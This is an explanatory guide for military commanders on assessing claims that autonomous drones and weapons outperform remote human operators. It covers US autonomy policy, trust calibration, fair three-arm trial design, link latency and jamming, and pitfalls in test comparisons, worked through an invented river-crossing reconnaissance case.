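# How commanders can judge autonomous military systems against remote human operators

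## What commanders are asked to trust, and under which rules

An autonomous military system is a vehicle, weapon or sensor that carries out some part of its task without continuous human control. Navies have used these systems against incoming missiles since the 1980s, and image-recognition software has since given small, cheap drones comparable abilities. The usual alternative is a remote operator, a person who controls the vehicle continuously over a data link. Commanders now hear that autonomous systems stay on task longer than remote operators (persistence), find or hit the right target more often (precision), cause fewer accidents and unintended casualties (safety), and are more likely to work when needed (reliability).

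Advocates tend to make only part of the claim at a time. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, argues for persistence. It writes that autonomous platforms send less data than remotely piloted ones, which "will enable them to operate for extended periods" where communications are poor or the enemy blocks them. President Trump addressed precision and safety in his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026), writing that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", provided that the armed forces adopt it appropriately. He also told agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, but that instruction does not show that it already is.

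Booz Allen names the alternative and gives a mechanism that an engineer could check. Trump's sentence names no alternative, so it is unclear whether a strike is meant to be precise compared with a remote pilot's, with an artillery barrage or with last year's software. Not all developers agree that the technology is ready. Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, has insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. When the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against that use, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

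The following case and its figures are invented for teaching. A brigade commander must watch a river crossing where enemy jamming cuts the data link for much of the day. Her remote operators lose the picture from their drone whenever the jamming starts. A developer offers her an unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies its own route, uses onboard software to pick out vehicles, and reports them once the link returns. She has to decide whether to use it, for what, and how closely her staff should check its reports.

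### Remote control, supervised autonomy, full autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and makes the decisions. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, over a satellite link and decides when it fires. Under supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can detect, track and shoot at them while sailors stand by to stop the gun. Under full autonomy, the machine acts with nobody standing by to stop it. Once launched, the Israeli Harpy circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the radar it finds, and no person approves the individual target.

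These levels apply to individual functions, so one vehicle can combine several. A drone may navigate by itself while a person aims and fires its weapon. The river drone navigates and detects by itself but carries no weapon, and an artillery officer some kilometres away makes any decision to shoot. Commanders therefore learn little from being told that a drone is autonomous unless they are also told which functions it performs alone.

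American policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". This includes supervised weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which a sailor can stop but which needs no further action from him to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank targets for the operator, or home in on the one chosen.

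The department defines target selection narrowly. Choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank and leaving the weapon to find examples does not, because the department excludes a general class or type of target from its term "specific target group". A munition ordered to destroy any tank of a given model inside a ten-kilometre box is therefore autonomous, however carefully a person drew the box. Some homing missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to keep everything except the chosen target out of the seeker's view. The category of these missiles depends partly on how people use them, so a commander who changes the procedures may change the category.

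Two disputes about these definitions affect what a commander may assume. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 text. The text still defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter less than it first appears. In the second dispute, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions but otherwise keep them.

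The department exempts unarmed platforms such as the river drone from the directive, including its testing and approval rules. If the drone reports a vehicle and the artillery officer orders fire on it, a person has selected the target, but everything the officer knew about it may have come from the drone's software. Because the directive doesn't cover that software, the commander must ask for evidence about it herself.

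### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how well a machine performs a given task under given conditions. Trust is a person's attitude toward the machine, and reliance is whether the person uses, checks or overrides it. The three can easily be mismatched. An artillery officer may say he distrusts a drone but still act on its reports because he has no other way to see the crossing at night.

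In their 2004 research review, *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They added two refinements that suit military use well. Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. A commander who trusts the drone "about 80 per cent" in all weathers has poor resolution, even if 80 per cent is right on average.

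Suppose that nine in ten of the drone's vehicle reports are correct in clear weather, but only five in ten are correct under smoke and camouflage netting (both figures are invented). After a clear week, the artillery officer stops comparing the reports with other sources. When smoke drifts over the crossing, he overtrusts the drone by still not checking its reports, and half of the targets he passes to the guns are farm machinery and wreckage. The commander can then react to these errors with undertrust, ordering a remote operator to confirm every sighting, even in clear weather. Because the jamming keeps the operator's drone away, good reports are out of date before anyone acts on them.

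Researchers have studied both errors in experiments, and both harm military operations. In their review, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) warned that gaps in research on trust could keep American forces from gaining the speed and endurance expected of autonomous systems. They also thought the near-term danger lay less in machines replacing people than in systems that fall short of technical expectations and in inexperienced troops who misuse them. The technology has advanced a long way in the six years since, but better software does not by itself reduce the danger of misuse, because troops who have watched a system improve have more reason to stop checking it.

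### Who knows what

The information a commander needs to decide how far to trust a system is spread among several people. The developer knows how the software works and which images were used to train it, but also wants to sell it. The tester knows how the system performed in trials, which covered only certain terrain and certain days. The approving official sees the whole file, but usually before the system has been used in combat. The commander knows the enemy, the terrain and the consequences of a mistake, but often hasn't seen any raw test data. The operator knows how the system has behaved in recent use.

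On paper, the Department of Defense requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in what a weapon can do, and to make sure that commanders understand the limits of its autonomy under realistic conditions. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region, must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, which they can do only if someone has told them what those were.

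A survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, gives some reason for doubt. It questioned ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common such gaps are across the Pentagon, but it does show that a commander can ask the person building a system whether anyone will monitor it and get no answer.

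Testers' independence also matters. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has run Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Anyone who receives that task force's results should find out how separate its testers are from the colleagues responsible for deploying systems.

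### Directive 3000.09

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive's central rule is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The department does not define "appropriate", and the appropriate level may differ between a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

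Under the directive, a commander may exercise judgment before an engagement, by deciding to launch a certain weapon into a certain area for a certain time. Designers must build the weapon to stay within such limits, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within them must break off or request more input from an operator. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each engagement, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, corrected that belief and the related one that the directive bans autonomous weapons. The phrase "human in the loop" is absent from the 2023 text as well.

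British policy sounds stricter. The Ministry of Defence said in its 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also opposed AI-enabled weapons that work without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, although "context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for argument as "appropriate" does.

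The 2023 directive requires the services to test each weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, so that faults found in the field can be fixed. When developers change the software after the first operational test, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, and they must test each new operating state separately. The department counts jamming, decoys, coding errors and poor interaction between people and machine as possible causes of failure, so a developer cannot exclude a loss to jamming from the system's failures.

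The Department of Defense asks for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated, but its directive gives no numerical pass mark. The department explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. Its research chief is responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The testing rules do not require a comparison with a remote operator, so a weapon can meet all of them and still be worse for a particular mission than the crew it replaces.

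In addition to testing, an autonomous weapon must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These three officials must verify, among other things, that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that someone will monitor changes in the environment and in the data the system receives, and that lawyers have finished their review. An approved weapon may have to repeat both reviews if a new algorithm, target set or operating environment makes it substantially different from what the officials approved.

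Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

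Exemptions from senior review depend on how a weapon is used, so a commander who changes the use may need approval. A supervised gun that guards an airbase against drones is exempt, but a commander who wants to move the same gun forward to select and attack enemy vehicles must get approval first. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The United States Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* addresses that power under the heading "Notification of waivers".

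### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum sets the aims of the update (deliberate adoption of AI, respect for the chain of command) but does not prescribe any wording or order the department to drop the rule on human judgment. It also defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. By these definitions, the river drone could be perfectly reliable in clear weather but not at all robust.

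It is unclear whether the updated directive exists. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave early September as the deadline, but by the start of December there was no public report that the department had issued or postponed the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo setting deadlines for the new command, whose mission is to "deliver persistent combat power". The article does not mention the directive. The department may have finished the update and kept it internal. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public, so a commander should ask the legal staff which version is in force.

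The suspicion of an unpublished change is plausible, because the Pentagon had made one that spring. In April it approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to strike, but did not disclose it. Bloomberg's reporters read the document. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move towards supervised autonomy in the terms used here. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a chapter on the future and authorise no weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the effects of strikes and for obeying the law of war, whatever tool the staff has used. Asked about the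 doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is the department's account of its current practice, which the published directive does not oblige it to continue.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste within a week of the memorandum. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he argued that a rushed update which weakened safeguards or reviews would risk strikes on friendly troops and on civilians in host countries (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that a single bad incident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflight, which gives an adversary reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked Hegseth how the department would guard against this and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Nobody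 outside the department had seen the text when Gallego wrote, and he identifies a risk without showing that the department has cut any safeguard.

The administration argues that delay can also harm people. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded their own autonomous systems. Hegseth applied this argument to procedure in a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

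The argument is strong for counter-drone weapons, because a base without them is under attack while the paperwork is processed. It is weaker for other systems. While the brigade commander waits for her river drone, she loses whatever her remote operators cannot see, which might be a great deal or very little, depending on how often jamming stops them.

The officials in charge of Project Agincourt want commanders to base their trust in the new systems on evidence. "Evidence will decide outcomes," Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October, and they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The evidence is to come from competitions, exercises and combat, so some of it will arrive only after troops have begun to depend on the systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no date for the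 start of operational testing.

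## Turning a claim into a fair comparison with a remote operator

Competitions and exercises can settle an argument about a machine only if the developer and the commander agree beforehand on what it is supposed to do better. "More precise than a human" is too vague. Precision might mean identifying the right vehicle or locating it to within a few metres, and the human might be a veteran Reaper crew or a recruit with a hobby drone.

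Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or impossible to test, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything nearby. A requirement that the arm shall not contact objects would also forbid it to touch the tool. If the engineers instead list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit something they left out. Officers writing for human crews can leave such details unsaid because people fill in the gaps, but someone has to write them down for a machine.

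### The six parts of a testable claim

Testers can check a claim once it states a task, operating conditions, a measure, a threshold, a comparator and a required confidence. Suppose the river drone's developer tells the brigade commander that the drone "identifies targets more precisely than a human operator". The table uses invented figures to show what the developer's claim would still need before testers could check it.

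| Part | What it settles | Answer for the river drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What must the system do? | Watch two kilometres of river for six hours and report military vehicles within an hour of their arrival |
| Operating conditions | Where, and against what? | Day and night; smoke and netting on half the watches; jamming that cuts the link for about half of each watch |
| Measure | What do the testers count? | The share of reports that are correct, and the share of vehicles present that the drone reports |
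| Threshold | How much better must it be? | At least ten percentage points more of its reports correct; share of vehicles found at most five points lower |
| Comparator | Better than what? | A rested, qualified crew from the brigade, with the same drone and camera and the best link available |
| Required confidence | How sure must the testers be? | 90 per cent |

The full claim is: "On six-hour watches over the crossing, the autonomous drone will have a share of correct vehicle reports at least ten percentage points higher than that of a qualified brigade crew using the same drone and camera. The share of vehicles present that it finds will be no more than five percentage points below the crew's. The watches will take place by day and night, with smoke and netting on half of them and the link jammed for about half of each watch. Testers will accept the claim only if their results support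 it at 90 per cent confidence."

The claim has two measures because a drone could easily do well on either one alone. It could get a perfect positive predictive value, the share of reported targets that are real, by reporting only one obvious tank in six hours. It could also avoid missing any targets by reporting every warm object on the riverbank.

The ten-point margin is a military judgement that depends on what the brigade must spend on training and spare parts to adopt the drone, and on how much harm a wrong report could do. The commander should therefore set it herself, before the trial. Ninety per cent confidence means that if the drone's real advantage were smaller than ten points, it would pass a trial of this kind by luck at most one time in ten. Reaching that confidence may take more watches than the brigade can fly.

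The developer may object to some of the conditions and offer a claim about performance in clear daylight instead. That claim is still testable, but it covers much less of what the commander needs, and she should not accept a success in daylight as a substitute for a test in smoke.

She should also avoid adding rules about how the drone does the job. The Department of Defense warns that people often write requirements around the way they do a job themselves, although a machine may do it well in a different way. A human crew circles back for a second look at a suspicious shape. If the drone gets the same answer from a single pass with an infrared camera, the testers have no reason to mark it down.

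### What a remote operator sees, and how late

The comparator deserves as much study as the machine, because most of the case for autonomy rests on the weaknesses of remote control. When a person flies the river drone from a distance, each correction passes through seven steps:

1. The camera records an image of the riverbank.
2. An onboard computer encodes the image, compressing the video to fit the link and discarding some detail.
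3. The link carries it to the ground station.
4. The ground station decodes it and shows it on a display.
5. The operator looks, works out what she is seeing and decides what to do.
6. The ground station sends her command back over the link.
7. The drone turns, climbs or moves its camera.

The delays at each step add up. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for aircraft that crews control through satellites, citing a 2005 Dutch report. The low end is close to a physical limit for geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, because a radio signal needs roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down again. The picture and the command must each make the trip, so the operator faces a delay of half a second to two seconds, not counting the time she needs to think. A truck moving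 at 36 kilometres an hour covers five to twenty metres in that time.

Satellites in low orbit shorten the distance a signal has to travel. SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports that General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, flew one with a low-orbit link in December 2022. According to the company, early testing indicated significantly less delay.

A line-of-sight radio signal crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, so almost all the delay comes from the camera, the encoder and the display, and it varies with the equipment. Testers can measure it by pointing the drone's camera at a running clock and photographing the clock and the operator's screen together. For years the Air Force had Reaper crews near the runway handle take-off and landing, which avoided the satellite delay when the aircraft was closest to the ground. An autopilot can now take off and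 land the Reaper over a satellite link, though a crew must still monitor it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

Whether a second of delay matters depends on the task. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots each fight twelve dogfights against a computer opponent in a virtual-reality simulator, with six delays and two starting positions. He scored their final positions from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to 1, directly behind him. A delay of a quarter of a second for the whole loop made no significant difference from either starting position. A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began slowly. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground. The fastest satellite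 loop in Thirtyacre's range takes half a second, which is longer than the quarter-second delay.

Lim (2026) found a similar problem among remote drivers, who kept consistent control up to a delay of 0.3 seconds but had significantly more collisions beyond that. Past 0.4 seconds, they tended to put arrival ahead of safety, driving faster and finishing sooner. A tester who recorded only completion times would have wrongly concluded that delay improves driving.

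Neither finding is very relevant to watching parked vehicles from a hovering drone, where a one-second delay hardly matters. If the brigade commander's developer argues for autonomy because it reacts faster, she can ask which part of the river mission requires faster reactions. Following a truck through a village might, but counting trucks at a crossing does not.

Jamming matters more to her. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, jamming a Reaper's satellite link would not make the aircraft crash, but its crew might be unable to observe the area until it had flown clear of the jamming. That article promotes General Atomics' autonomy software, but people who fly the aircraft share the worry. Writing from an Air Force drone unit, Yuji and Bryce called dependence on civilian satellites the "Achilles heel" of remotely piloted operations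 in *Accelerating Change*.

A link that survives the jamming may still carry too little data. In a research paper for the Air Force's staff college, Baghal noted that video from Predators and Reapers uses a lot of satellite capacity, which had not kept pace with improvements in cameras. When capacity runs short, the operator gets blurred images, fewer frames per second and a small field of view. Blur can make a tank resemble a lorry, and a low frame rate makes slow movement hard to notice. With a narrow view, she sees one stretch of bank at a time and may miss a column entering the water behind the camera. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control* describes tests of graphical overlays, predictive displays and cameras that turn with the operator's head. The tests found that good design could partly make up for poor images without using more of the link's capacity.

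Onboard software avoids most of these losses because it has less to send, as Booz Allen argued, and works on the image before compression. This is a real advantage of autonomy, so testers should not cancel it out by feeding the software degraded video. But the software is still vulnerable to some kinds of jamming. An enemy who disrupts satellite navigation can send an autonomous drone to the wrong bend of the river, and Thirtyacre expects delayed, inaccurate and jammed sensor data to affect an AI pilot much as link delay affects a human one.

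Russian and Ukrainian troops fly small drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them. The cable carries sharp video to the operator and commands to the drone without noticeable delay, and radio jammers can't disrupt it. But its length limits the drone's range, its weight reduces the payload, and trees, wire or another drone can snag or cut it. If such a drone can reach the crossing, the brigade's best remote operator is one using a cable, and the developer can no longer use jamming to argue for the autonomous system.

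### A trial with three arms

A fair trial keeps the vehicle, the sensor, the mission and the enemy the same and varies only the control. For the river drone it would have three arms:

- In the remote arm, a crew flies the drone and watches its video. When the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, such as circling or flying home.
- In the autonomous arm, the drone flies its route and sends its reports with nobody correcting it.
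- In the supervised arm, the drone does the same, but a person checks its reports and can redirect it whenever the link is up.

Ground-vehicle researchers have developed parts of this design. In *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving*, Witus, Ellis and colleagues (2010) compared continuous remote driving with "point-and-go" control, in which the operator marks a goal on the screen and the vehicle works out the steering. They made this comparison with degraded communications. In *Evaluating mobility vs. latency in unmanned ground vehicles*, Gorsich, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) saw a growing need to evaluate military vehicles at different delays and in every mode from pure remote control to full autonomy.

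*Evaluating Mobility Performance of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Cole, Crean and colleagues, 2024) provides a nearly ready-made baseline for remote driving. It combines data from simulations in which people drove three types of vehicle remotely, over three courses, with delays from zero to one second, and shows how average speed and lane-keeping error change with delay. A tester who has measured a link's delay can use these relationships to estimate how a remote driver would perform over it, which makes it harder for a developer to flatter its system by comparing it with a slow driver. The relationships cover only following a path at speed, so testers should not use them to estimate how well a crew finds camouflaged vehicles.

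The supervised arm is the easiest for commanders to skip, although it is probably closest to how the brigade would use the drone. Comparing it with the autonomous arm shows what the supervisor adds. If the two score the same, she may be approving everything the software sends, or the jamming may have cut her off for most of the watch. The testers should therefore log how long she was connected and how often she intervened. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate the person and the machine together, including whether users can notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) or generative AI, so a commander whose system relies on either should ask which procedure the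 testers followed instead.

The record should also include staffing. Forces News reported that a Reaper needs a pilot and a second crew member to run its sensors and guide its weapons. If one supervisor can watch four river drones, the supervised drones might find fewer vehicles each than the remotely operated ones but far more per soldier. In a two-week Army simulation that Military Times described in October 2026, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of robotic vehicles and aircraft, and the workload they reported stayed stable as missions grew more complex. That makes it plausible that one person could run several machines, but the result came from one formation in a simulator, so a brigade should measure its own ratio of machines to people.

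The order of runs needs care because the light changes, crews learn the ground, and the troops playing the enemy get better at hiding. If the remote arm always flew first, the machine would face a more practised enemy. The testers can group the watches in threes, one for each arm, and draw the order of each group at random from the six possible orders. Thirtyacre used a balanced Latin square, a schedule in which every condition appears equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often. He also kept his pilots from knowing which delay they had. A drone's crew will always know whether they are flying it, but the officer who marks the reports right or wrong need not know which arm produced them.

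The enemy should have the same troops, equipment and orders in every run, and the same freedom to adapt, without having to follow the same script. A sensible opponent jams the link to a remotely flown drone, but he might leave an autonomous drone's link alone and put out plywood tanks as decoys. Making him jam in every run favors the autonomous system, because jamming is the threat it handles best.

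The developer should also not see the test data before the trial. The Department of Defense requires independent test data that share nothing with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. For the river drone, this means filming the trial at a crossing the developer has never had pictures of, with some vehicles and some clutter that are new to the software. The department also wants testers to count how often a system performs tasks it was not meant to perform. Neither of the two measures in the claim would reveal a problem if the drone reported every vehicle correctly but twice strayed over a neighbouring brigade's position.

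### How a comparison misleads

Developers can usually win a comparison without falsifying anything by choosing a weak opponent. A crew with only an hour's experience on the controls will lose to almost any software, and a crew at the end of a night shift may lose too. Tiredness is a real weakness of human operators, and a trial of long watches should reflect it, but the crew should work the same shifts and get the same relief as they would in the field. The Department of Defense says testers must account for factors including the operator's experience, training and proficiency, and the quality and delay of the display.

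A trial can also be unfair if the remote crew is well trained but poorly equipped. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues tested software that compensates for delay by predicting where a remotely driven vehicle is heading. If the brigade could have such an aid by the time the autonomous drone arrives, the remote crew should have it in the trial.

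Sceptics of autonomy can also make the comparison unfair, by measuring the machine against an ideal crew from the training manual. The Department of Defense recommends using established standards of human proficiency as a baseline, but admits that a relevant standard may not exist. Where one does, it usually describes what a qualified crew can do with a working link, and the brigade's crews have a working link for only half the day. Using exceptional people can also distort the comparison. Thirtyacre recruited experienced flight leaders and preferred graduates of the elite weapons schools, and one of them averaged 0.67, a strongly offensive position, at the longest delay. This did not undermine his study, because he compared each pilot with himself at different delays. But a trial that matched one such pilot against a machine would mostly measure that pilot's skill, so several ordinary crews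 make a better comparator.

When two systems get different mixes of missions, the worse one can score higher overall, and the totals can still look reasonable. In an invented example, a brigade crew is right in 95 per cent of its reports in clear weather and 60 per cent in smoke, while the drone is right in 90 and 50 per cent. The staff are careful with the new machine, so they send the drone on 18 clear watches and 2 smoky ones, and the crew on 8 clear and 12 smoky. If every watch produces the same number of reports, the drone scores 86 per cent overall and the crew 74, even though the crew is better in both conditions. Random assignment prevents this. When a commander has only field records, in which nobody assigned missions at random, she should compare results within each kind of weather and ignore the total.

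A difference in sensors can create the same illusion. A developer who compares an autonomous drone carrying a new thermal camera with a crew using an old daylight camera is testing the cameras rather than the autonomy. A commander who can buy only what is on offer may reasonably want to compare whole packages, but she should also ask what the crew could do with the new camera, which may be cheaper than the autonomy.

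Leaving out unfinished missions can reverse a result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a remote crew and an autonomous drone are each assigned 20 watches, with ten vehicles present on each watch. The remote crew loses its link and abandons 8 watches without a report, but finds nine in ten vehicles on the other 12. The autonomous drone fails on 2 watches and finds seven in ten vehicles on the other 18.

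| | Share found, finished watches only | Share found, all 20 watches |
|---|---|---|
| Remote crew | 108 of 120 (90%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Autonomous drone | 126 of 180 (70%) | 126 of 200 (63%) |

The crew's 90 per cent accurately measures how well people recognise vehicles when they have a picture. But the commander needs to know how many vehicles she will hear about, so an abandoned watch counts as one on which she heard about none. The same rule applies to developers who leave out the runs in which their drone crashed, got lost or needed a restart. Testers should count every watch the brigade ordered, including those on which the drone never left the ground.

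### When no person could do the task

For part of each watch, no radio signal gets through to the river drone, so nobody could operate it remotely. The real alternative is then not to send the drone, and the commander has to ask whether she is better off with its reports than without them. The lack of a remote operator does not show that the drone is useful, though a developer may conclude that the drone is better by default.

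The answer depends on how her staff use the drone's reports. Half of them are wrong in smoke, so six hours of jamming might produce 20 reports, 10 of them of real vehicles (the total is invented). Without the drone, she would have no reports. If the artillery officer uses them to decide where to look first when the jamming lifts, finding ten real vehicles justifies checking ten false reports. If he fires on all 20, ten of his targets are false, and a farmer may be standing beside one of them. So at the same accuracy, the drone is better than nothing as a guide for other sensors but may be worse than nothing as a source of targets.

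Warship crews face a clearer case. An incoming missile leaves too little time for a sailor to aim a gun by hand, so it would be pointless to compare Phalanx, an automatic gun, with a human gunner. The captain can instead compare a ship that has Phalanx with one that relies on its decoys and defensive missiles.

Before accepting that no person could do the task, the commander should check whether someone could do it another way. An operator might be able to reach the crossing with a drone on a cable. A cheaper drone could also fly a fixed route through the jamming and record video for an analyst to watch afterwards. This second option is a particularly useful comparison because the drone navigates without a link but a person still identifies the vehicles. If the analyst's reports arrive soon enough and are right more often than the autonomous system's, the brigade needs a drone that can fly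 alone but doesn't need it to identify vehicles.

She might also send scouts to the riverbank. Compared with that option, the drone has the advantage of keeping soldiers out of danger, but so does any other uncrewed vehicle that can do the job. Ukrainian forces already use ground robots to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and most of those robots are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to two retired Army leaders whose analysis Military Times summarised. The developer can therefore credit autonomy with keeping soldiers safe only during the hours when a remotely operated vehicle could not do the job.

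## What a test report can and cannot show

Few brigades can run a three-arm trial themselves, so a commander usually has to work out how much of a report on someone else's test applies to her mission. Suppose the river drone's developer tells her in a two-page report that the drone completed 20 six-hour watches over a training area without a failure, meaning that it returned usable reports every time. (The 20 watches are invented, like the other river figures.) She needs to know what kind of test this was, whether 20 watches are enough, and how closely the training area resembled her crossing.

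### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company demonstration | The parts can work together at least once | How often they fail, and in what conditions |
| Simulation | How people and machines might work together; which conditions deserve live runs | Whether real sensors, radios and enemies behave like the modelled ones |
| Developer's test | Whether the machine meets its specification, and where it breaks | How typical users would fare with it |
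| Independent operational test | How often typical users succeed in the tested conditions | Other terrain, other enemies, later software |
| Combat record | What a real enemy does to the system | What it missed, and whether a remote operator would have done better |

An operational test is usually more useful than a combat record for comparing an autonomous system with a remote operator, because testers know how many vehicles were present and can give both systems the same missions. To learn how an enemy responds, however, the commander should prefer the combat record.

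Scout AI, an American start-up, demonstrated an autonomous attack in central California in 2026. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the mission began with a single command phrase. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) planned the mission and assigned parts of it to smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and its drones. Without human intervention, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them flew to an unarmed truck and blew it up.

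The strike showed that software can carry out every step from a typed order to an explosion, any of which could have failed. But at 95 per cent confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only a success rate below 5 per cent. Jacobs mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic, and no comparison with a remotely flown drone attacking the same truck. The company's technology chief said that the software is designed to follow defined rules of engagement, but a strike on a lone truck at a test site hardly tests whether it does. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told reporters that the United States needs such technology to compete, but that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development. A commander who saw the strike would have good reason to ask for a test before including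 the system in a plan.

Simulations let researchers repeat a mission safely and watch how people cope. The two-week simulation with 13 soldiers that Military Times described was an Army Research Laboratory study. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, one of the Army's planned new aircraft, and small drones that the whole formation shared. People controlled the opposing force, so the enemy could react. The researchers found that the soldiers' workload stayed stable and that they adapted quickly and coordinated well.

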